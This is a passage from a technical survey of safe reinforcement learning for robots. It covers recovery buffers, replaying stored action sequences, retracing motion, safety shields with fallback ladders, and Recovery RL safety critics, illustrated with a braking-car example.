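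With the standard number of clusters, PPO with the buffer still had a final failure rate of 0.45 on the goal-reaching task and 0.31 on each of the other navigation tasks. The final rates were 0.10 on the block task, 0.21 on the pen task and 0.25 on the egg task.

Later methods have much lower failure rates on related tasks. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) trains a policy to raise its reward and lower an estimate of long-term risk at the same time, without storing any recoveries. On two goal-reaching tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a more recent suite, its policies broke a constraint in 4.91% and 0.48% of episodes, compared with 50.17% and 46.89% for CPO. These tasks differ from the 2021 versions, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a failure rate of 0.45 is no longer a strong result for navigation.

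### The number of clusters and the size of the danger zone

Hsu and colleagues varied the number of clusters to see how similar two states should be before they share recoveries. They set it to the number of entries $N$ raised to the powers 1/10, 1/3, 1/2 and 8/10. For a buffer with 10,000 entries, this gives two or three, about 22, 100 and nearly 1,600 clusters, respectively.

The smallest number of clusters gave the highest failure rate on five of the six tasks, as expected when very different states share a cluster. On the goal task, for example, the rate was 0.56, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for the larger numbers. The exception was the block task, where the rate was 0.05 with the fewest clusters and 0.08 to 0.11 with more. Among the three larger numbers of clusters, failure rates on any one task differed by at most 0.06. A brute-force search did about as well as the square-root rule on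 the navigation tasks but worse on the egg task (0.33 against 0.25).

The size of the danger zone had a clearer effect. In navigation, the threshold is a radius around each trap. For the egg, it is a margin below the 20-newton force limit, so with a 1-newton margin, danger begins at 19 newtons. On most tasks, a larger danger zone led to fewer failures. With the block, a large zone did not help because it did not isolate the moment when the block starts to tip.

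In navigation, the threshold does not depend on the agent's speed, so a fast agent may already be unable to stop when the lookup starts. The car's distance check had the same problem.

### What the storing rule loses

The braking car from the previous section illustrates a recovery that takes several steps. It acts every half second and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in either direction. The danger zone begins 4.5 m from the wall, and the cost at distance $d$ is $1 - d/9$, which is 0.5 at the edge of the zone and 1 at the wall. The buffer is empty, and the policy's own actions get the car out of danger.

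| Step | Distance from the wall | Speed | Cost | Action | Entry in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 m | 3 m/s towards | 0.64 | accelerate away | none |
| 2 | 2.00 m | 2 m/s towards | 0.78 | accelerate away | none |
| 3 | 1.25 m | 1 m/s towards | 0.86 | accelerate away | none |
| 4 | 1.00 m | 0 m/s | 0.89 | accelerate away | none |
| 5 | 1.25 m | 1 m/s away | 0.86 | accelerate away | none |
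| 6 | 2.00 m | 2 m/s away | 0.78 | accelerate away | none |
| 7 | 3.25 m | 3 m/s away | 0.64 | coast | coast, at 3.25 m |

After the last step, the car is at 4.75 m and the cost is 0.47. The six accelerations saved the car, but the buffer contains only the coasting that followed.

Now suppose the car approaches the wall again at 3 m/s and is 3.25 m away. It needs 2.25 m to stop, so it still has a metre to spare. If the features contain only the distance, this state matches the stored one exactly. The policy may correctly propose accelerating away from the wall, but that action is not in the candidate set, so the algorithm replaces it with coasting. Half a second later, the car is still moving at 3 m/s but is only 1.75 m from the wall, so it can no longer avoid a crash.

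Adding the velocity to the features separates the two states, but the buffer then has no entry for the approaching car. K-means still assigns the car to the nearest cluster, however far away it is, so with only one entry in the buffer, the car would coast into the wall as before. A limit on the distance to a match would prevent this mistake, but the buffer would still contain no recovery action for the car's state.

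Every entry in the buffer comes from a state one step away from safety, so more experience doesn't teach the agent what to do in states where it needs several steps to recover. The algorithm repeats the lookup at every dangerous step, but it can only chain together actions that each worked one step from safety.

The experiments used both kinds of features. For the block and the pen, they included the object's vertical position and velocity. For navigation, Hsu and colleagues used a grid map of the agent's surroundings. Unless it has a separate channel for motion, such a map looks the same whether a trap is approaching or moving away. When the traps are fixed, the missing motion information is harmless if the agent stops completely after each move, but risky if the agent carries momentum.

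A narrower danger zone would have produced a better buffer entry. If danger began at 1.5 m, the car would leave the zone in step 5, and the buffer would store the action of accelerating away at 1.25 m. That is also the right action for a car approaching at that distance, if it is moving slowly enough to stop. The rule works best when the agent can cross the danger zone in one step, because the last action is then the whole recovery. But such a narrow zone gives a fast car too little warning, which may be why larger zones did better in most of the experiments.

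### Choosing by reward

When a cluster contains several recoveries, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest reward, although all the candidates are supposed to restore safety. Suppose a warehouse robot has escaped from similar corners in two ways. Reversing earned no reward and lowered the cost from 0.7 to 0.2. Squeezing past the shelf brought the robot closer to its delivery and earned a reward of 1, but lowered the cost only from 0.51 to 0.49. The algorithm chooses to squeeze past the shelf because that earned more reward. It cannot compare how much each action lowered the cost because the entries do not include costs.

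The buffer also doesn't record how often an action fails. If a retrieved action does not end the danger, its entry doesn't change, so an action that worked once in 20 attempts can rank above one that always worked. The algorithm can also store actions that only coincided with a recovery. When a moving trap drifts away from the agent, the cost falls, and the algorithm stores whatever action the agent was taking as a recovery.

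*Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) uses a memory of failures to choose actions by risk. The memory holds the last few steps before a simulated robot falls or collides. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, usually five or ten. The algorithm retrieves similar states from the memory and favors the proposed action that is least like the worst actions stored there and has the lowest estimated risk.

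Miao also sets a maximum distance for a match, which the safety buffer lacks. In tests with a one-legged hopping robot, a limit of 0.03 worked well. At 0.01, few memories matched and the robot learned more slowly at first. At 0.50, the robot became too cautious and its best return was much lower. Miao's memory was designed to speed up learning and stores no recovery actions, but the tests suggest that a designer would have to tune such a limit for a safety buffer too.

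### Starting with an empty buffer

The buffer has no recovery actions to retrieve at the start of training, when the policy gets into danger most often. Hsu and colleagues give no rule for an empty candidate set. The natural choice is to execute the action the policy proposes, but this leaves the agent unprotected until it first recovers by chance. That may happen quickly in navigation, where one move away from a trap can be enough, but it will take much longer for a robot that needs seven well-chosen steps.

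The rules also limit which actions can be added to the buffer later. Once the clusters exist, every dangerous state belongs to one of them, and the lookup always returns an action from that cluster. When in danger, the agent therefore takes only actions that are already in the buffer or, if actions are continuous, roughly match ones that are. New entries can record a known action in a new state, but they cannot add a new kind of action. The car above could never again try accelerating away from the wall while in danger.

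Varied recoveries collected during the initial training could prevent this, but the published description of the algorithm does not mention storing any then. A designer could also sometimes let the policy's proposed action through, which would allow the buffer to gain new actions but cause some extra failures. If the stored actions are too varied in a task with only a few possible moves, however, a large cluster may come to contain all of them, and the algorithm then accepts whatever the policy proposes.

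Even with these changes, the buffer would store only the last step of a recovery. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conclusion. They propose using short action histories, which they expect to improve the choice of recoveries.

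## Extending the buffer to short action sequences

If the safety buffer stored short action histories, an agent could repeat a whole escape from danger instead of only its last step. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) met the same limit with a different method in *MORTAR*, which uses a learned safety prediction to repair one unsafe action at a time. They suggest that a series of repaired actions may work better in tasks that need continuous control.

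Nobody seems to have published a version of the buffer that Hsu and colleagues proposed, so the design below is a construction that nobody has tested as a whole. Researchers have tested some of its parts in other systems: a distance limit on matches, a memory of failures, and the retrieval of one corrective action at a time. They have also tested a simpler alternative, in which a robot retraces its own recent motion. Two parts appear to be untested for recovery, namely storing every stage of a recovery as its own entry and ranking recoveries by their most dangerous moment.

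### Recording a whole recovery

The recorder keeps a running list of the steps the agent takes while in danger. As before, danger begins at a graded cost of 0.5, and a cost of 1 is a failure.

```
recent = empty list

at every step:
    b, c = features and cost of the current state
    a    = the action the agent executes
    c2   = cost of the next state

    if c >= 0.5:
        add (b, a, c2) to recent
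        if recent has more than L steps, drop the oldest

        if c2 = 1:                        # the agent failed
            add recent to the warnings
            clear recent
        else if c2 < 0.5:                 # back in the safe set
            for each step i in recent:
                peak = highest c2 from step i to the end
                add (steps i to the end, peak) to the buffer
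            clear recent

at the end of an episode, clear recent
```

The recorder keeps every action the agent takes between entering and leaving the danger zone, including those taken while the cost is rising. This matters for the car from the previous section, which got closer to the wall during its first three steps of braking. Some agents move along the edge of the danger zone and would fill the buffer with trivial recoveries. To prevent this, a designer can require the agent to spend a few steps in the safe set before the recorder stores anything.

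The inner loop stores every suffix of the sequence, meaning the actions from some step onwards. If seven actions saved the car from 3.25 m, the last six would have saved it from the place it reached one step later, so that recovery adds seven entries to the buffer instead of one.

The limit $L$ can be fairly short, because dropping the oldest steps still leaves a complete recovery from a later state. $L$ should cover the time the machine needs to stop and leave the danger zone. For example, a car that enters the zone 4.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s needs nine steps of full acceleration away from the wall.

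If the program copies each suffix, it has to store $n(n+1)/2$ actions for a recovery of $n$ steps, or 1,275 for 50 steps. Storing the recovery once, with a list of starting positions, reduces this to 50 actions, but the lookup still has to search 50 entries per recovery.

The design resembles some forms of episodic control, in which an agent remembers what earned a high reward and does it again. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) showed that such an agent could learn some difficult tasks much faster than the deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time. *Continuous Episodic Control* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to continuous actions. Classical versions store each state-action pair separately. The foraging agents in *High-fidelity social learning via shared episodic memories enhances collaborative foraging* (2024) instead keep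 their latest steps in a short-term buffer and move the whole ordered sequence to long-term memory when it leads to a goal. An earlier paper, *Towards sample-efficient episodic control with DAC-ML* (2020), attributes a similar agent's fast learning to the order of its memories. Both papers tested how well agents find rewards, so they provide weaker evidence about how well agents get out of danger.

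Long recoveries rarely happen by chance. If an untrained policy picks at random between accelerating towards the wall, coasting and accelerating away, it has a 1 in 729 chance of picking the six accelerations that saved the car. A simulator can help fill the buffer. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), an AI agent takes one state in which a robot has failed at its task and shifts the robot and the objects slightly to create many similar states. It runs a recovery program from each one and keeps only the successful runs as training data for the robot's policy. The same procedure could supply a buffer with recoveries before the real machine gets into danger.

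### What to learn from failed recoveries

Miao's memory of failures steers the agent away from actions that resemble earlier mistakes, and is the closest published test of the warnings. With a simulated humanoid, it raised the average episode length early in training from 431 to 829 steps, out of a possible 1,000. Miao also used the method to train a real two-legged robot to climb stairs with 10 cm steps.

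In a recovery buffer, such warnings can mark the wrong action as the cause of a failure. The earlier car that was 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s crashed even though it braked fully, so its warnings would include full braking at 3 m. A car at the same distance moving at 3.4 m/s needs 2.9 m to stop, so it can avoid the wall only by braking fully. A rule that avoids actions resembling past failures would discourage full braking here too.

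The warnings are safer to use in two other ways. If the agent was replaying a stored sequence when it failed, the buffer can lower that sequence's rank. If most attempts from some region of the danger zone end in failure, the danger zone probably starts too late there, and the designer should enlarge it.

### Finding a recovery that fits

The features still need to include velocity when the sequences are longer. The stored recovery passed 3.25 m twice, once while approaching the wall and once while moving away. If the features include only distance, a car at 3.25 m matches both the full seven-action sequence and the final coasting, and the coasting looks better in the stored data because it never came near the wall.

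With velocity included, these two states are far apart, but the buffer still needs a limit on how distant a match may be. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) tested such a limit with a memory of single actions. Their agent starts with a baseline policy, a controller that is safe but performs poorly, and builds up a memory of cases, each containing a state, an action and an estimate of future reward. If the nearest case is within a distance $\theta$ of the current state, the agent uses that case's action. Otherwise the baseline policy takes over until the agent returns to a familiar state, and the agent stores what the baseline policy did.

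The first approach was to store every case. In a helicopter-hovering task, 100 episodes of the baseline policy gave 600,000 cases, but an agent that always copied the action from the nearest one kept crashing. Each action was slightly wrong for the actual state, and the errors added up until the helicopter reached a state unlike any in memory. With the distance limit, an agent learned to park a simulated car from at most 207 cases. After 40 to 50 attempts it hardly needed the baseline policy, and it had no collisions in this phase.

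García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between consecutive states while the baseline policy runs. For the car's seven-step recovery, this gives about 1.3 if a metre and a metre per second count equally. With this threshold, the buffer does not confuse approaching with leaving, because those states are 6 apart. But it still matches a car at 3.25 m and 4 m/s to the recovery that began at 3.25 m and 3 m/s, although the faster car can no longer stop. A car at the same position moving at 2 m/s is safe, yet it is just as far from the stored state as the faster car.

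A designer can avoid this by accepting a stored sequence only if it began in a state at least as bad as the current one. With constant acceleration $a$ away from the wall, the distance left after time $t$ is

$$d(t) = d - vt + \tfrac12 a t^2 .$$

If the car starts at least as far from the wall as it did in the stored recovery, and approaches no faster, repeating the same actions keeps it at least as far away at every moment. This assumes the brakes are at least as strong as before and there is no obstacle behind the car. For a robot hand holding an egg, it may not be obvious which of two states is worse.

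With more complicated observations, the distance measure may have to be learned. In *RESETTLE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a neural network trained on video and robot data to turn camera images into vectors, then look for the closest image among successful demonstrations of the same task. Miao trains the features to reflect how badly an episode ended. García and Fernández use a simpler approach, but they tested it only on tasks where ordinary distance was already known to work.

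If several recoveries fit, the buffer should select the one with the highest minimum margin, where the margin is 1 minus the cost. The calculation leaves out the starting state because no action can change it. In the earlier warehouse example, reversing out of the corner ranks above squeezing past the shelf, with a minimum margin of 0.8 against 0.51. The comparison is fair only between recoveries that start from similar states, since one that starts near the edge of the danger zone will have a good margin whatever the agent does.

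A buffer used for a long time also has to delete entries. García and Fernández remove the cases that the agent uses least, and they acknowledge that this may discard valuable experience of rare situations. In a recovery buffer, entries for rare situations are often the ones that matter most. It would be better to delete a sequence when the buffer holds another that starts from nearly the same state and has a better worst margin.

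### Replaying seven actions with weaker brakes

Suppose the car approaches the wall again at 3 m/s and is 3.25 m away, where the stored recovery began. The buffer returns the right sequence, which is to accelerate away from the wall six times and then coast. But the car now carries a heavy load, so it accelerates at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s².

| Step | Distance in the recording | Distance in the replay | Speed in the replay | Action |
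|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 m | 3.25 m | 3.00 m/s towards | accelerate away |
| 2 | 2.00 m | 1.94 m | 2.25 m/s towards | accelerate away |
| 3 | 1.25 m | 1.00 m | 1.50 m/s towards | accelerate away |
| 4 | 1.00 m | 0.44 m | 0.75 m/s towards | accelerate away |
| 5 | 1.25 m | 0.25 m | 0 m/s | accelerate away |
| 6 | 2.00 m | 0.44 m | 0.75 m/s away | accelerate away |
| 7 | 3.25 m | 1.00 m | 1.50 m/s away | coast |
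| End | 4.75 m | 1.75 m | 1.50 m/s away | |

The car avoids the wall by 25 cm, but the sequence ends at 1.75 m, deep in the danger zone. A mechanism that ends recovery after seven actions would now return control to the task policy, which may drive straight back towards the wall. Recovery therefore has to continue until a condition is met, here a distance of more than 4.5 m.

The gap between recording and replay grows with the square of the time, from 0.25 m after one second to 1 m after two and 2.25 m after three. Long sequences are therefore much riskier to replay than short ones. If the load had reduced the acceleration to less than about 1.38 m/s², the car would have hit the wall, and no other sequence could have prevented it.

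The agent can use the stored sequence in three ways.

The agent can replay the recorded sequence blindly, executing all seven actions without checking the results. This needs no sensors during the recovery and can suit very short manoeuvres, but it fails when anything differs from the recording. For this reason, *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark that starts robots in the middle of a mishap, has the policy choose each action from a new observation. The robot can then respond if an object has moved, the gripper is in the wrong state or the arm touches something unexpectedly.

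**Checking at every step.** The agent compares each new state with the recorded one. After half a second the car is moving at 2.25 m/s instead of 2, so it is braking too weakly. But it is already braking as hard as it can, so the best choice is to continue the replay, and the worst would be to stop and return control to the task policy. A check therefore helps only if the agent has something better to switch to, such as another stored sequence or a backup policy.

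**Using only the first action.** The agent executes only the first action of the sequence it retrieves, then searches the buffer again from the new state. With all seven suffixes stored and a distance limit of 1.3, this works for the car. The lookups return eight accelerations and then coasting, and the car leaves the danger zone after nine steps at 4.75 m. The extra accelerations occur because each lookup matches the car's actual state and ignores how many steps have passed.

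The buffer hardly needs sequences when it is used in the third way. It could store separate state-action pairs, as García and Fernández do, as long as they come from the whole recovery and not just its end. Much of the shortfall in Hsu and colleagues' buffer therefore comes from which steps it stores.

Chen and colleagues' tests support retrieving one action at a time. They used robot policies that output action chunks, which are commands for several future steps. Their system samples two chunks from the policy. If the two differ strongly at two decisions in a row, it discards the chunk and retrieves the closest demonstration. It then makes one move towards the robot's recorded position, and the policy takes over again with a new observation. On a benchmark of 10,030 altered tabletop tasks, this raised the success rates of three policies from 49.3% to 58.0%, from 70.0% to 73.7% and from 80.2%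 to 84.6%. The gains were largest when the robot started in an unusual position, with the best policy's success rate rising from 61.0% to 82.4%.

Part of the improvement came from a learned correction based on the camera images. Without it, the three policies still reached 55.9%, 72.9% and 83.1%, so most of the gain came from moving towards a remembered position. However, the tests measured task completion, and a robot arm that can pause has more time to recover than a car heading for a wall.

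Searching the buffer again at every step can make the agent switch back and forth between conflicting recoveries. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar, and the buffer contains one recovery that steers left and another that steers right. If small changes in the state make the lookup alternate between them, the robot drives straight into the pillar. To prevent this, the agent should keep following its current stored sequence unless the state drifts too far from the recording or another recovery becomes clearly better.

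Putting these points together gives the following procedure for replay:

1. When the cost reaches 0.5, collect the stored sequences that began within the distance limit, leaving out any that began in a clearly easier state.
2. Choose the one with the best worst margin and execute its next action.
3. Compare the new state with the recorded one. If they differ too much, or if the sequence has run out, search again.
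4. Keep control until the cost is clearly below 0.5, for example 0.4, like the latched systems described earlier.
5. If nothing matches, use a backup policy. Without one, the task policy's own proposal is all that remains.
6. After the recovery, update the sequence's record with the worst margin of any replay. For the car, the closest distance to the wall changes from 1 m to 0.25 m.

### Action chunks, macro-actions and options

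A macro-action is a fixed sequence of actions that an agent chooses as a unit, like the car's seven actions. An option is also chosen as a unit, but it has its own policy and conditions for starting and ending. The car's recovery becomes an option if the agent can start it only in matching states, adjusts it along the way and ends it at 4.5 m.

*Recova* (2026) describes a system built from units of this kind. It has a library of recovery skills for a robot arm, each with an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down". Either a learned policy or a short program carries out each skill. A monitor decides when to start a recovery and checks whether it worked, and a human operator gives a demonstration if no skill helps. A skill can work on a ring in a new position, whereas replaying recorded arm movements would miss it. However, a person or a program has to define the skills.

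Action chunks also commit the agent to several actions, but usually only briefly. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026), one policy executed ten actions from each chunk before taking a new observation, mainly to save computing time. A recovery buffer could execute two or three actions between observations, which would give some protection against switching without the growing error of a full replay.

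### Ending on a condition in practice

Landeg and Tambe's experiments show that a poorly chosen condition can be worse than a count. They worked with vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. A small added network estimates the probability that the robot will fail to complete its task. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the arm retraces its recent motion and the unchanged policy tries again.

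One study compared retreats of a fixed length with retreats that lasted until the estimated probability of failure fell below a second threshold. For the model $\pi0.5$, a fixed retreat of 50 steps, triggered at a 90% probability of failure, raised the success rate by 0.84 percentage points. Retreating for 50 to 150 steps until the estimate fell below 20% lowered it by 1.92 points. For SmolVLA, the conditional retreat did slightly better than the fixed one, but within the margin of error. $\pi0$-FAST gained 7.08 points with one conditional rule and 0.76 with another that required longer retreats and a lower estimate.

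A likely reason is that every retreat used steps from a limited budget, so long retreats left less time for the task. The condition also depended on a learned estimate, which can stay high after the robot has reached a good position. The car's condition is a measured distance, and ending its recovery early risks a crash rather than a delay. Still, a recovery needs a time limit as well as a condition. When the limit runs out, the agent should stop or call for help, not resume the task as if it had recovered.

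### Going back the way the robot came

A robot can retrace its recent motion without having recovered before, because it has just recorded everything it needs. Landeg and Tambe tested retracing on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated household tasks with several stages. The success rates of the three models rose from 61.0% to 68.4%, from 94.7% to 96.3% and from 85.3% to 92.4%, so unfinished tasks fell by 19%, 30% and 48%. The comparison robot had the same total number of steps, so extra time doesn't explain the gains.

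The controller records the arm's movements rather than the policy's commands because, if an object blocks the arm, reversing the command would carry the arm past its earlier position. The controller also reverses the gripper's movements, so retreating to a point before the grasp opens the gripper again.

On the easier sets of tasks, retracing made little difference and sometimes did slight harm. When a robot rarely fails, interrupting even a few runs that would have succeeded can cancel out the benefit of rescuing failures. On one set, $\pi0.5$ succeeded 124 times for every failure, so turning 1% of its successes into failures would have outweighed rescuing every failure.

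Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, make a reverse manoeuvre part of a longer list of fallbacks. Their robot considers up to 16 action chunks at a time, and a shield removes those that fail any of eight checks, including collisions, joint limits and stopping distance. It executes only the first steps of the chosen chunk. If no chunk passes, the robot works through a ladder of four responses until one succeeds:

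1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that the designers have verified in advance.
2. Replay a short reverse manoeuvre from a buffer of recent states, back to the last state in which some chunk passed the checks.
3. Plan again with more candidates, a shorter horizon and more variety.
4. Ask a human to take over by remote control, and record what happened.

The order makes sense for a machine with momentum because the robot stops before it tries to retrace its path. Safety depends on the first response, stopping, which should always be available because the shield allows a chunk only if the robot could still brake safely after the steps it is about to execute. The other responses get the robot moving again.

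This holds only if the shield's model uses conservative estimates of what the robot can do and the space that the sensors report as free is really free. Zhong and colleagues list several things that can break these assumptions, including a load that lengthens the stopping distance (as with the loaded car above), a transparent obstacle, and a person who steps into the way after the check.

They tested the system in the LIBERO-Long simulator, with 600 episodes for each version:

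| Version | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision | Use of the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 0% |
| One-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 6% |
| Full shield | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| Full shield and learned ranking of chunks | 62% | 3% | 8% |

The full shield had far fewer collisions than the one-step check, as the car's stopping problem would suggest, although the two differ in more than the stopping-distance check. The results give little evidence about the reverse manoeuvre, because Zhong and colleagues report no test without it and, despite planning to report how often the robot reached each response, give only the total. They list a "recovery" rate, but it is 48% for a version that never used the ladder, so it must measure something else. They did not test the ladder on a real robot.

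### When reversing cannot work

Reversing commands fails for any machine that keeps moving by itself. If the car starts at rest and accelerates towards the wall at 2 m/s² for half a second, it moves 0.25 m and reaches 1 m/s. Reversing that acceleration for another half second only slows the car to a stop, and it travels another 0.25 m towards the wall in that time, so it ends up half a metre closer than it began. To get back, the car has to stop and then steer for its earlier positions, using whatever commands this takes.

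Landeg and Tambe's controller moves the arm back but does not restore the objects it has disturbed. A crushed egg stays crushed when the robot hand opens, and a toppled block stays down when the arm withdraws. Contact on the way back may also push objects further. The controller cannot help if the mishap has made the task impossible or if the robot needs a new way of handling the object.

The agent also has to check the way back like any other path, because an aisle that was empty three seconds ago may now contain a person or another robot. Even when the way is clear, retracing takes time and is inexact. On a second benchmark, Landeg and Tambe compared physical retracing with returning the arm instantly, which is possible only in a simulator. Instant return raised success by 5.72 percentage points, and physical retracing raised it by 2.80.

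Finally, the robot may make the same mistake again. A deterministic policy will repeat its actions if it returns to exactly the same state. Landeg and Tambe's robots had some chance of doing better because the arm came back to a slightly different position, the objects had moved or the policy sampled other actions, but the experiments don't separate these causes.

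## Learning a recovery policy and training the task policy beside it

A learned recovery policy can produce an action in any state, including states that match no stored recovery. It needs a training signal that separates good recovery actions from bad ones. As with the safety buffer, the task policy has to learn from episodes in which it did not choose every action.

*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2018) trains a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy returns the agent to where episodes begin, and it takes over when its value estimate indicates that the agent could not get back from the next state. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues argued that a full reset can be impractical or inefficient. For example, a warehouse robot that gets too close to a shelf does not need to drive back to its charging station. Their recovery policy only has to reach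 a nearby low-risk state.

### The critic, the threshold and the switch

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state $s_t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a failure ends the episode. The safety critic estimates

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,c_{t+k}\Big].$$

An episode contains at most one failure, so at most one term of the sum is nonzero. With $\gamma = 1$, the critic gives the probability of ever failing. A smaller $\gamma$ gives less weight to distant failures.

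The critic can learn this from single steps. If $s_t$ is a failure, the sum is 1 and nothing follows. Otherwise the first term is zero, and the rest is the same sum starting one step later, multiplied by $\gamma$. This gives the critic's Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Training moves the left side towards the right side, one recorded step at a time. Information about a crash therefore spreads backwards, first to the state just before it and then to earlier ones.

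At every step the task policy proposes an action, and the critic estimates its risk. The designer sets a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon,\\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Whether the recovery policy takes over depends on the task policy's proposed action as well as the state. When the robot is near a shelf, the recovery policy may take over if the task policy proposes accelerating but not if it proposes braking.

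The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low $Q_{\text{risk}}$. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions. The model-free version trains a network to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based version uses a learned dynamics model to simulate sequences of 5 to 15 actions, adds up the critic's estimates along each sequence, and executes only the first action of the sequence with the lowest total.

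Both versions build a long recovery one action at a time. After each action, the task policy proposes another and the critic checks it, so a seven-step recovery consists of seven separate decisions. This can work because an exact critic accounts for everything that follows an action. In the model-free version, however, the critic is the only source of information about later steps, so errors in its estimates lead to errors in the recovery.

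A critic needs examples of failure to learn from, so the designers collect some on purpose before task training begins. In the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. These examples don't need to show how to do the task. The designers use them to pretrain the critic and the recovery policy, which then keep learning from the agent's own experience.

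### How early the warning comes

A failure certain to happen $k$ steps from now has a risk of $\gamma^k$, so it triggers a recovery only if $\gamma^k > \varepsilon$. Together, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ determine how many steps of warning the recovery policy can get. The table lists the settings of the model-free version for the six simulated tasks and the physical robot, along with the resulting steps of warning.

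| Task | $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Longest warning | Recorded steps before training (failures among them) | Failures with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 steps | 8,000 (455) | hardly any failures |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 steps | 8,000 (778) | hardly any failures |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 10,000 (1,163) | 83% |
| Maze from images | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 steps | 20,000 (3,466) | 72% |
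| Object extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 20,000 (363) | 95% |
| Object extraction, moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 20,000 (896) | 55% |
| Physical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 6,000 (649) | 0% |

Two steps of warning can be too few for a machine with momentum. Suppose the car from the earlier sections drives towards a wall at 4 m/s, covering 2 m per step, and its task policy has not learned to brake. At 4.5 m from the wall, coasting would lead to a collision on the third step. With the Maze settings, the risk is $0.5^3 = 0.125$, below the threshold of 0.15, so the car coasts. The warning comes one step later, when the car is 2.5 m from the wall but needs 4 m to stop. With the settings for Navigation 1, the warning would have come at least 8 m from the wall.

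Raising $\gamma$ gives earlier warnings. In the navigation tasks, however, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a very high $\gamma$ spread the estimated risk over so many states that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart.

### What the experiments of 2020 found

In the first four tasks, a simple agent had to reach a goal without touching walls or obstacles, in one case with only camera images as input. In the other two, a robot gripper had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any. One of these tasks added an arm that swung in and out of the workspace. The physical test used a da Vinci surgical research robot. The robot received overhead images of 48 by 64 pixels and had to bring its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching the printed obstacles.

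Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five ways of training a single policy for both reward and safety. Four of the five used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison mostly isolates what each method does with the critic's estimate. The measure was

$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{failures}+1},$$

counted over the whole of training. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the physical robot it was about 3 times as high, although there were only three runs and two rivals.

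The ratio can give a useful agent and an overly cautious one the same score. An agent with 99 successes and 9 failures scores 10, as does an agent with 9 successes and no failures. But the separate counts of successes and failures mostly support the method. It was among the safest in every simulated task, and it succeeded at least as often as the next best method in all but the task with the moving obstacle.

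The model-free recovery policy did much worse than the model-based one in both block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning made up for errors in the critic. If so, the one-action, model-free policy relied too heavily on the critic in these tasks.

In the first block task, removing pretraining made results far worse, while removing updates during task training made them only slightly worse. The number of recorded steps could fall from 20,000 to 1,000 before performance suffered much.

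### Which policy the critic should assume

The critic's equation must assume which policy acts after the first action. In Recovery RL it is the combined policy (the task policy with its overrides). *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the critic as measuring the safety of the task policy and argues that this makes the agent too cautious. The paper compares the agent to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never learns to use them. With an expert beside him who can take over in time, the beginner could keep practising.

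For example, suppose the car is 7 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. If it coasts and the untrained task policy stays in control, it hits the wall on the fourth step. The risk is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, which exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the switch rejects coasting. But after one step of coasting, the car would still be 5 m away, and full braking would stop it in 4 m. A critic that evaluates coasting followed by the recovery policy therefore gives it a risk of zero.

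Zhang and colleagues train their critic on that assumption. The combined policy in Recovery RL should reduce the problem, since the recovery policy prevents some of the crashes. The problem does not disappear, because early in training the poor actions the task policy proposes still affect the estimate whenever they pass the check.

Their change also affects what the recovery policy learns. If the critic assumes that the task policy acts next, the recovery policy learns the best single action to take before handing back control, whereas if the critic assumes that the recovery policy continues, each action can begin a longer recovery. Zhang and colleagues note that the second assumption lets training combine good parts of several recorded episodes into one recovery that none of them contains.

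They use "dead end" for a state from which every policy fails, which is an unrecoverable state in the terms used here. Suppose that failure always follows a dead end within $H$ steps and that nothing is random. Under their definition, an action that leads into a dead end has a risk of at least $\gamma^H$, even if the recovery policy is the best possible. An action that leads to any other non-failure state has a risk of zero. Setting the threshold at

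$$\varepsilon=\gamma^{H}$$

and executing only actions below it therefore keeps the agent out of every dead end while rejecting nothing else. The car takes four steps to stop from 4 m/s, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ the threshold should be about 0.06. The 0.15 in the earlier example was too high.

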